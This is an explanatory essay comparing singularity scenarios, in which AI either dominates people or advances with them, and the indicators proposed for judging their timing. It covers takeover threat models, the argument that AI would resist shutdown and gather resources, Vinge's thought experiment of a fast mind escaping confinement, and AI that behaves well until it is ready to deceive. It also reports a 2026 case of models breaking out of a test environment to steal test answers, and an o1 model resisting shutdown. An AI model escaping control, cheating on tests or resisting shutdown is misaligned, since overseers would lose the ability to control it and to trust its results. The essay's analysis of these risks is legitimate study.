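# Competing scenarios for the technological singularity and the indicators used to judge their timing

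## What the singularity is and what would count as a sign of it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than today's human intelligence drives change faster than people can foresee or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Those who expect a singularity disagree about how it would happen. In a *dominance scenario*, AI surpasses people and comes to make the important decisions, whether by force, with people's consent, or gradually without anyone deciding that it should. In a *collaboration scenario*, people and machines reach superhuman ability together, as teams or by physically merging, and people continue to set the goals. A third view is that no singularity will occur.

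Until recently, nearly everyone who wrote about the singularity placed it in the future. In 2026, several technology executives began saying it had already started. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk made one in January, and Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, made another in July. In August, the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said only that the world was in the "foothills".

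These people were looking at different things. Stripe's founders pointed to a sharp rise in the rate at which people start companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*. Clark was thinking of the pace of science. Whether any of them is right depends first on what "singularity" means.

### Four meanings of the word

The oldest meaning of the singularity comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, though only at second hand. His friend and colleague Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing the way people live. This appeared to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the idea only one sentence, and he did not explain what would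 cause the break or mention thinking machines.

The mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge (1993) defined the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence in *Technological Singularity*, an essay he first wrote for a NASA symposium. Such an intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities at ever shorter intervals. Vinge compared this change to the evolution of human intelligence. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would open a similar gap between itself and us. That gap also makes the future after the singularity opaque to us, and Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, called it "as unimaginable to us as opera is to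 a flatworm". He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, which Vinge did not consider enough for a singularity. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used Vinge's term for a period when technology changes so fast that it irreversibly alters human life. His definition adds that people combine their own brain power with that of their computers during this period.

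In the popular sense, the singularity is the moment when AI escapes human control. The philosopher Adrià Harillo Pla starts from this reading in *Technological Singularity* (2026), but concedes that the term has no clear definition. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, Amnon Eden blames films such as *The Terminator* for a cruder version in which hostile robots rise up. Eden points out that most serious authors reject that plot and worry about machines that are indifferent to people. Vinge also expected a loss of control, but as a consequence of superhuman intelligence. Defining the singularity by loss of control alone would include even a fairly unintelligent program that nobody could switch off.

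An event from 2026 shows how much the choice of definition matters. In October, OpenAI put online 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased AI model, addressing more than 370 open problems, some of them famous. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs. This is a fair candidate for a singularity within mathematics in von Neumann's sense, because the field moved faster than mathematicians could follow. In *Import AI 477*, the text of his speech to the IMF, Clark (2026) similarly defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep up, and he offered AI's mathematical results as part of his evidence.

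The same 722 papers fall short of Vinge's stricter wording, which requires minds that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension, because they show extraordinary output in only one field. They have no bearing on Kurzweil's merger because they did not involve joining anyone's brain to a machine. Publishing the model's papers also did not mean that OpenAI had lost control of it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through a similar list of definitions in July 2026, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, and found that none had been met. He argued that people could still switch the systems off and had not merged with them. His post predates the October papers, so its low estimate of what AI can do is out of date. His complaint that none of the executives had defined the term was fair in July, but Clark has since given his own definition. The argument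 about the off switch does not depend on how good the models are at mathematics.

### Routes to it

Vinge never tied the singularity to AI alone. In 1993 he listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about, and by the time of his article in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) he had added a fifth:

- Artificial intelligence: engineers build a computer that is itself superhumanly intelligent.
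- Networks: a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces: the link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology: scientists improve the human brain directly.
- Digital Gaia: the processors and sensors embedded in ordinary objects come to work together so well that the whole amounts to a superhuman being.

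Vinge called the approach through interfaces and networks *intelligence amplification* (IA), which means using computers to raise human ability instead of building a separate machine mind. He suspected it was easier because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of intelligence in humans.

Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, counted the number of possible routes among the strongest arguments that the singularity will happen, since any one of them might lead there. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a lasting stall in computing would delay four of the five routes. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the first three depend on better computer hardware, and Digital Gaia clearly does too.

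The routes also differ in how easy the result would be to recognise. Vinge thought the network route would leave the most room for argument about whether the singularity had happened, because it need not produce a superhuman individual. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because everyday objects would behave strangely.

Eden sorted accounts of the singularity into two families. In the first, machines become superintelligent, and authors usually describe the outcome as dangerous. In the second, humans become superintelligent by merging with their technology, and authors are usually hopeful. He thought much of the disagreement over the singularity came from people confusing the two. Vinge's AI and Digital Gaia scenarios belong to the first family, and his interface and biological scenarios belong to the second. His network scenario, in which a network and its users become superintelligent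 together, doesn't fit well in either.

Eden's families differ in who becomes superintelligent, while the "dominance" and "collaboration" scenarios also differ in who makes the decisions. Often the same group does both, but Vinge warned that amplifying individuals could produce "a rather sinister elite", and people outside it might have little say.

Eden also proposed that every careful account of the singularity includes superintelligence, acceleration and a break in human history. This list helps show where writers disagree. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for instance, accepts the first two but denies the break, arguing that on a cosmic scale superintelligence would matter no more than earlier jumps in complexity. But the list would exclude Ulam's sentence, which contains acceleration and a break but no superintelligence, even though Eden traces the term to it.

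### AGI, superintelligence and singularity

News reports often confuse artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and the singularity. *AGI* is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. *Superintelligence* is an intellect far better than the best humans in almost every field. Both are levels of ability, whereas a singularity is a shift in the pace of change, which reaching either level does not by itself produce.

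The usual link between AGI and superintelligence is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. If each round made the next one fast or large enough, the result would be the runaway growth that the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The journalist Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, treats AGI as a milestone that could precede the singularity, because matching people across the board is different from improving without limit or human direction. AGI could improve slowly after it arrived, and then Vinge's runaway would not follow. Superintelligence could in principle arrive without AGI, in enhanced humans, and the acceleration that Ulam described requires neither AGI nor superintelligence.

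Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superintelligence. Weak superhumanity is a mind of human quality that runs very fast, while strong superhumanity is different in kind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, running fast enough to live a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Measurements of how quickly a machine works are therefore evidence only about weak superhumanity.

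### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge's 1993 essay also contains an early list of *indicators*, which he called symptoms. Indicators are things people can measure now to judge how near a scenario is.

He expected automation to take over higher and higher jobs. Software for algebra and computer-aided design already relieved people of low-level drudgery, and truly productive work was increasingly done by a smaller, more elite group. Near the singularity, the old predictions of mass technological unemployment would finally come true. This is the easiest of his symptoms to count, but machines have displaced workers for two centuries, so the sign is a rise in the level of the jobs being lost.

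Vinge also expected ideas to spread ever faster, with even radical ones soon becoming commonplace. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the symposium version of the essay, Vinge (1993) wrote that ideas that had once taken decades to sink into the culture now seemed to take about eighteen months. He had no data for this and acknowledged that he might be losing his imagination with age.

Vinge also thought the event that set off the runaway would probably surprise even the researchers, perhaps while they were adjusting a few settings on a model that had never done anything remarkable. Because this surprise would come with the singularity itself, it would give no advance warning. How much warning any indicator can give depends on the speed of the change. In a passage of his 2008 article quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge imagined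 one successful experiment transforming the world within hours. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, expected machines to grow more intelligent generation by generation, over a period in which people would change as well. Yearly measurements would be much more useful for tracking the gradual change Brooks expected than for anticipating a transformation within hours.

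Vinge also said what he would expect to see if he were wrong. In 1993 he thought that, in that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design work. In 2007 he described a future in which nobody learns to write the necessary software. Large projects fail beyond rescue, demand for faster chips disappears, and programming remains a job for software engineers. Clark describes nearly the opposite in 2026, with one person able to produce programs that used to take a team. That counts against Vinge's 2007 scenario but doesn't settle whether progress will accelerate out of control.

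### Four questions for an indicator

Many more indicators have appeared since 1993, and people on every side quote them with confidence. Four questions help in judging what each one is worth:

1. Does it measure what it claims to measure?
2. Is there good reason to expect its trend to continue?
3. Does it bear on general intelligence, or on one skill?
4. Does it tell the scenarios apart, or only show that AI is improving?

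In the summer of 2026, commentators cited the shrinking time between releases of new AI models as a sign of acceleration. Shivam, using figures compiled by Forbes, reports that 444 days separated Anthropic's releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. The company's next frontier model followed 186 days later, and another came 73 days after that. The dates are reliable, but the intervals measure how often a company releases products. Companies decide partly on marketing grounds when an improvement deserves a new version number, so gains in ability need to be measured separately.

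The trend in those gaps is no more reliable. Each gap was about 60% shorter than the one before. If that pattern had held, the next two would have lasted about 29 and 11 days, but by late July the average gap for 2026 was around 60 days. Vinge, who relied on hardware trends himself, admitted in 2008 that using a trend for outright forecasting invites embarrassment.

Release dates also don't show which abilities improved, which matters because machine ability is so uneven. Chess programs could already beat almost all human players when Vinge wrote in 1993, but general intelligence did not follow. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who deny that there is any "single ladder" for people and machines to climb, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. Clark would reply that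 one underlying technology now produces results in mathematics, biology and the running of laboratory equipment, which was never true of a chess program. An indicator can help settle this only if it tests the same model on many unrelated tasks.

The fourth question is the hardest to satisfy. Release gaps would shrink whether AI were on its way to taking over or advancing together with people, and they could also shrink for a few years before progress levelled off. To separate dominance from collaboration, an indicator has to show who is making the decisions, and even dramatic evidence can be ambiguous on that point. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during a security test with reduced safeguards, had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. The author James Barrat took this as proof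 that AI had slipped from human control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, did not think the models had set their own goals, because they had pursued the high score they were told to pursue. The two agree about how capable the models were, but the incident is ambiguous about who was in control because people chose the objective and the models chose to break in to achieve it.

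## The case that machines will surpass people and take over

The dominance scenario rests on two claims, that machines will far outperform people and that they will then gain control over the important decisions. Each claim needs its own argument, since a chess program can beat every grandmaster without gaining control over any important decision. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing made both claims. Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and concluded that we should "therefore" expect them to take control at some stage. Getting from the first claim to the second takes much more argument, and later writers have put much of their effort into supplying it.

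### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic argument for superiority comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most writers date to 1965. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
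3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Step 3 follows from the first two by definition, so the argument depends largely on whether anyone can build a machine that fits the definition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century, but nobody did. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025, makes a more recent case that it is possible. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Engineers can also sometimes give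 an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. These examples are good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit. They are weaker evidence of how fast machines will pass it in other fields, because scientists, for example, don't get the clear result that a Go program gets after every game.

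The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, doubts that present methods will lead to such a machine. He argues that AI systems improve against objectives that people supply, and that nobody could have written down an objective for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. He accepts that many of the AI proofs of October 2026 are correct, but doubts that these methods can invent new concepts. However, natural selection produced brains that discovered calculus without having an objective for it.

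Step 2 is true but incomplete, because building a better AI takes more than thought. Good also compared his machine with one clever person, whereas thousands of researchers work on today's systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could make up this difference in numbers. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

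Chan and colleagues also name four frictions that could keep step 4 from following. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and data. Some tasks may resist automation. Some processes, such as training runs that can last three months or more, take time however clever the researcher is. They think AI could overcome these frictions but call the evidence preliminary and mixed. Good's definition doesn't settle whether step 4 follows, because a machine that designs a slightly better successor satisfies step 3 even if no explosion results.

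Klainerman raises a different objection to step 4. AI systems already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes. Klainerman thinks this is a long way from a process that sustains itself without people, and compares it to the attempt to make life from simple chemicals. Chemists can make many of the components of a cell, but they can't get them to keep one another going. The comparison shows how misleading progress on components can be. It is imperfect, though, because nobody has a working artificial cell in which to swap parts, whereas AI research already works as a whole with people in it, and machines can take over one job at a time.

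Whether machines that surpass people also take over depends on the condition in step 5. Good was hopeful about it, and his 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had written that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. However, the condition as Good phrased it in 1965 is close to circular, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, and its answer would be useful only if they could already trust it. MIRI points out that an AI can act docile when that is convenient without being docile.

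### Competition and confinement

Vinge complained that Good had not followed his own argument to its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. But humans, unlike the rabbits, would design their successors and have a chance to test them first. Anyone who argues that machines will dominate therefore has to explain why the designers would waste that advantage.

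Vinge argued that competition would keep the work going even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He thought each advance in automation brought such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, rejects this kind of inevitability. He borrows an image from Alex Roland's history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people still decide whether to walk through it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks technology develops by itself, but it is less effective against Vinge, who worried that many people stand at the door and only one has to go through. Events in September 2026 fit Vinge's view fairly well. According to Klainerman, Anthropic's chief executive called for slowing the development of the most advanced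 models, and OpenAI kept racing. A binding agreement among all the leading developers would test Jedlička's argument much better than one company's appeal does.

If people can't stop building such machines, they might still be able to confine them. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed confining superhuman devices and using their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. For every hour that passed for the masters, the prisoner would have the equivalent of about 114 years to think, and would surely find a way out.

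This prisoner is superhuman only in Vinge's weak sense, a human-like mind that runs faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be far harder to control and would presumably escape by means the jailers had never thought of, but nobody has seen one. Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to life after the singularity, and complained that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to assume the weak kind. Weak superhumanity is easier to believe in, since it requires only human-level minds and fast hardware. But such a mind might keep human limits too, and Vinge expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

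Vinge's thought experiment also assumes that the jailers have no help. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* objects that advanced AI should be compared with people who have advanced technology of their own, including other AI systems. AI guards could think as fast as the prisoner. This is a serious answer to the argument from speed, but people would then need to know whether they can trust the guards. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, which shows that confinement can fail well before the prisoner is superhuman, at least when engineers make mistakes or relax the safeguards.

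Vinge was sceptical of building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, so competition would favour the dangerous version. This argument is weakest where buyers want the rules, since a bank, for example, has little use for even a very capable assistant if it can't trust it with the accounts.

### Why almost any goal could lead to conflict

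Machines could surpass people without wanting to rule them. Evolution gave people their appetite for status and power, and a machine need not share it. Those who expect machines to take over mostly agree. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, expected the danger to come from indifference, because an AI might use the scarce resources people need to survive for something else.

The computer scientist Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) illustrates the point with a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even without a fear of death.

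The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a pair of theses. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so that agents with very different purposes will tend to pursue the same ones:

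- Survival: an agent that still exists tomorrow can go on working towards its goal.
- Stable goals: it is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future self still has that goal.
- Better thinking: improved reasoning and information usually lead to better decisions.
- Better technology: more efficient methods produce more of what it values from the same materials.
- Resources: matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

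Even a modest goal offers little protection. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check its count, because each check makes success slightly more certain and its goal gives it no reason to stop.

Bostrom also lists exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, or find expansion not worthwhile when rivals of similar strength already hold the resources. A broader limitation is that the argument concerns agents that persistently pursue something in the future, so it has little force for a program that answers a question and stops. MIRI replies that completing long, difficult tasks is nearly the same as pursuing goals, because such tasks keep running into obstacles, and companies are building AI to overcome them. On this view, such a system would treat a person trying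 to switch it off as another obstacle.

Training for long tasks plausibly makes AI more persistent. It is less clear whether an AI that persists through a month of engineering will also resist its own operators, since developers can train it both to finish the job and to stop on request. MIRI doubts that training an AI to stop would shape its underlying goals enough. Engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour, and they cannot choose the goals that form inside. Similarly, natural selection rewarded reproduction and produced people who like sweet and fatty food. That taste served them well before junk food existed, but it no longer does.

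MIRI adds that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. That may be true, but it does not show that bad goals are likely, because developers do not draw goals at random. They train on human writing and human feedback, which must make some goals far more likely than others. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% if governments do not act aggressively. A review in Lawfare finds their central thesis unproven, because nobody has settled how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

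In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system would not keep such an AI from taking Earth's sunlight. An AI that captured the Sun's whole output would give up only about 0.000000045% of it by leaving Earth its share. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault doesn't give to everyone who would like it. But because the fraction is so small, an AI would need to care about people only very slightly to spare Earth. The online *Resources for Chapter 5* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book therefore has to defend the stronger claim that AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount.

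Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI unsure of winning has to compare what it expects from conflict and from cooperation. Suppose victory would give it everything it wants and defeat nothing. If cooperation would get it half of what it wants, it should fight only when its chance of winning is better than one half, but if cooperation would get it only a hundredth, a one-in-fifty chance is enough. This gives people a reason to make cooperation worthwhile for an AI while they still have bargaining power, though the argument is much less reassuring once the AI is confident of victory.

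### Sudden and gradual takeover

In the sudden version of the scenario, an AI cooperates with people while this serves its goal, then turns against them once it expects to do better without them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect the conflict to be as one-sided as a chess game between a person and a modern program. This scenario requires an AI to have the wrong goal, gain a decisive lead and get past people's controls.

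*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeover that requires none of this. It argues that institutions serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, but more because economies, states and cultures have always needed people in order to function. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. Oil states are a partial precedent, because a government funded by oil depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them.

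Each step in handing control to AI benefits whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human approval loses business to a faster rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its enemies. Workers stop learning skills that AI will soon have, which makes them easier to replace. Remedies can also shift the problem from the economy to politics. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to rely on the state for money while it no longer needs their work or taxes.

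Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain comfortable or even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Neither requires any AI to want power, so the objection that machines need not want to rule does not apply to this version of the argument.

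A better objection is historical. Labour's share of income did not collapse during a century of automation, and a 1925 prediction that machines would make workers powerless would have been wrong. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with them at nearly all mental work. That difference is a reason to doubt the precedent, but it means the forecast depends on how complete automation becomes.

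Jedlička mainly objects that the gradual scenario leaves out resistance. Its feedback loops only make matters worse, while real societies also react against changes they dislike, and may do so before the changes arrive. Expectations have a similar effect in a bank run, where depositors who expect the bank to fail can bring it down. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and culture. The tobacco industry did this for decades, but many governments eventually restricted tobacco, so the example also supports Jedlička. His argument makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

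### Those who welcome the succession

Some people who expect machines to take over welcome it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec saw intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and was content to let them inherit the future. Vinge shared this view only in part. At best, he hoped that people would become their own successors and that those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly. Even then, he wondered what sympathy a mind that had grown for thousands of years could have for the person it once was.

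Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a problem for Moravec's view of intelligent machines as humanity's children. Parents can expect to recognise something of themselves in their children, but a superintelligence might have no curiosity, kindness or love of beauty. Bostrom later used the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a civilisation that keeps growing after human consciousness has vanished from it. Whether it would be good for machines to succeed humans therefore depends on what the machines value and whether they experience anything, and greater intelligence does not guarantee good values or the capacity for experience.

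### What one should see beforehand

If Good was right, AI should do a growing share of the work of designing AI. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms improve. Increases in these measures would be evidence that machines are getting closer to surpassing people, but little evidence that they will take over, because both could rise just as fast with people firmly in charge.

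The argument from instrumental goals makes a more distinctive prediction, that AI systems will more often resist shutdown, conceal what they are doing and gather resources nobody gave them as they get better at long tasks. Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* counts the behaviour of OpenAI's o1 model as an early case, and notes that experts had predicted such behaviour for years. The argument deserves some credit for this prediction, but a model might also resist shutdown because it is imitating stories about robots, or because its instructions put too much weight on finishing the task. The theory would gain more support if the behaviour appeared under many different goals, without prompting, and came back after developers had trained against it.

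Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because an AI capable of planning a takeover would have good reason to behave well until it was ready. MIRI observes that the first systems to attempt deception are bad at it. Tests should therefore be most informative while models can scheme but cannot yet hide it well. If researchers searched hard during that period and found almost no scheming, the case for a sudden takeover would be weaker.

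A gradual takeover should show up in ordinary statistics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track how much of popular culture people still create, how complex legislation has become, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security services. Prosperity would not be reassuring, because in a simple model they present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

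Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces them. A lawyer may file the same document whether they correct an AI's draft or sign it unread. An indicator that distinguishes these cases would have to record how often people change or overrule the AI's proposals, and whether they still could if it mattered.

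## The case that people and machines will advance together

Those who expect people and machines to advance together claim that a person and a machine can achieve more together than either can alone, and that the person will go on deciding what the work is for. They can accept that machines will outperform people at many tasks. Most of this case appeared in two engineering papers from the early 1960s, decades before Vinge connected it to the singularity.

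### Licklider and Engelbart

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computer scientist Licklider (1960) proposed that people and computers should work together as closely as the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The wasp depends on the tree for food, and the tree can't reproduce without the wasp. People would set the goals, propose hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work, such as plotting graphs and testing models against data.

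Licklider based this division partly on a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. In one case, he spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then saw what he wanted to know in a few seconds. As he acknowledged, one person's record is weak evidence for the exact percentage. But it shows how a machine that produces no original ideas could still make a scientist far more productive.

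Licklider distinguished symbiosis from what he called the "humanly extended machine", in which engineers try to automate a whole job, fall short, and leave people to do whatever the machine can't. The two can look the same from the outside, since in both a person and a computer share the work.

The engineer Engelbart (1962) argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that people extend their natural abilities through physical tools, language, methods of working, and training in all three. A better computer improves only the tools, so people get its full benefit only when they also learn new ways to think and work. Engelbart imagined an architect designing a building on a large screen. The computer calculates that one window will reflect strong sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

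Engelbart also proposed to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve later ones. He therefore wanted to begin with tools for computer programmers, who could use them to build better tools. This is recursive self-improvement with people involved in every round. He expected gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships. An airliner is perhaps fifty times as fast as a horse, so he was predicting enormous improvement but not runaway growth.

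### Why amplification might be the easier road

Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building AI because the human mind already works, while AI's builders would first have to figure out what it is. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also saw possible precedents in biology, where the microbiologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms drives much of evolution.

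This argument has become less convincing in one respect. Developers of modern AI didn't have to understand the human mind first, because they could train large systems on what people had written. But the brain is still hard to extend because nobody fully understands how it works.

A better argument for amplification is that people can use each advance in AI as soon as it arrives. A person who can always accept the machine's answer should do at least as well as the machine, and will do better whenever they have something to add. But this only works if people can tell when to defer, because overruling a better answer makes the team do worse than the machine alone.

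Vinge proposed several projects to develop amplification. One was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, because he saw little work on combining human players with strong chess programs to play better than either could alone. He also wanted artists to work with graphics programs as partners, and he wanted decision-support software to take guidance from its users as well as give them information. For groups, he suggested writing a kind of "Rules of Order" for networked teams, to keep discussions focused and use people's expertise without letting their egos interfere.

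In his 2010 talk, Vinge described a division of labour between brain and computer that he took from the science-fiction author David Brin. The computer would act as an extra layer of the brain and supply as much processing power as needed, while the organic part supplied desires and goals. This would avoid much of the danger in the dominance scenario, because the machine would have no final goals of its own. However, Brin's idea doesn't include a way to build such a system, and engineers would still have to make sure that a very capable processing layer didn't acquire goals during training.

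### Teams, networks and merger

People use "collaboration" for three quite different arrangements:

- **Teams:** a person works with a separate AI system, as Engelbart's architect does. Either can be replaced without surgery, and the person can stop using the machine.
- **Networks:** many people and machines form a group that is more capable than any member. Vinge considered the Internet the fastest-moving example in 1993.
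- **Merger:** a brain interface joins a person and a computer into one mind.

Each way of combining people and machines needs its own evidence. If a programmer writes ten times as much code with an AI assistant, that is evidence of what a person and a machine can do as a team, but not of what brain implants can do. Networks are also limited because, as Vinge noted, they can never include more than a few billion people, while the number of machines can keep growing.

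Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, is testing a feature that shows how easy it is to confuse these forms. According to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*, a user can think "Hey Neuralink" to start an AI agent that carries out a task. The implant carries the request, but the agent is still a separate system that the user asks for help, so the user and agent work as a team, with the implant as an input device.

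Kurzweil has the most ambitious plan for a true merger of people and machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected computers to match the processing power of the brain, which he put at about 10 million billion calculations per second. Scientists would then scan the brain, eventually with tiny robots travelling inside it, in enough detail to model its regions. People would gradually add artificial parts to their brains, and the non-biological share of their thinking would grow. *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, keeps this plan and describes connecting the outer layers of the brain to simulated neurons in the cloud.

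The neuroscientist David Linden objects that the spaces inside the brain are too small for such robots to move through. He also thinks Kurzweil confuses collecting data about the brain with understanding it, and that understanding grows only steadily even if the data grow exponentially.

Even if the programme worked, it's unclear how long people would remain partners. Kurzweil expects the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 alone to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence was in 2005. The biological part of a merged mind would then do almost none of its processing. Kurzweil replies that the change would be gradual and that the resulting intelligence would still represent human civilisation. This is reasonable if, as he believes, a person is a pattern that can survive the replacement of its parts. But a mind can change gradually and still come to want things the original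 person would have rejected.

### What brain implants can do so far

Merger requires a fast connection, and researchers usually measure its speed in bits per second. One *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely answers. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, because context makes many letters easy to guess. If a word takes up about six characters, including the space, it carries about 6 bits. This gives a simple conversion:

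bits per second ≈ words per minute × 6 ÷ 60 = words per minute ÷ 10

The table applies it to typical rates for speech and typing and to results from people with implants.

| Method | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 150 | 15 |
| Keyboard typing | 40 | 4 |
| BrainGate implant, typing | 22 | 2.2 |
| Neuralink implant, typing with imagined fingers | 40 | 4 |
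| Neuralink implant, speech | 75 | 7.5 |

The BrainGate figure is the top speed of two people with paralysis in an academic trial described in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink's typing figure comes from participants who matched ten letters to ten imagined fingers. Its speech result, announced in October 2026, comes from one participant in the first week of use. *«Телепатия»* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a word error rate of 5.8% for the system, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

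On these figures, the speech implant is faster than an ordinary typist and about half as fast as conversation. The absolute numbers depend heavily on how bits are counted. If every word in the 125,000-word vocabulary were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits. The implant would then reach 21 bits per second and conversation 42, so the implant would still be half as fast.

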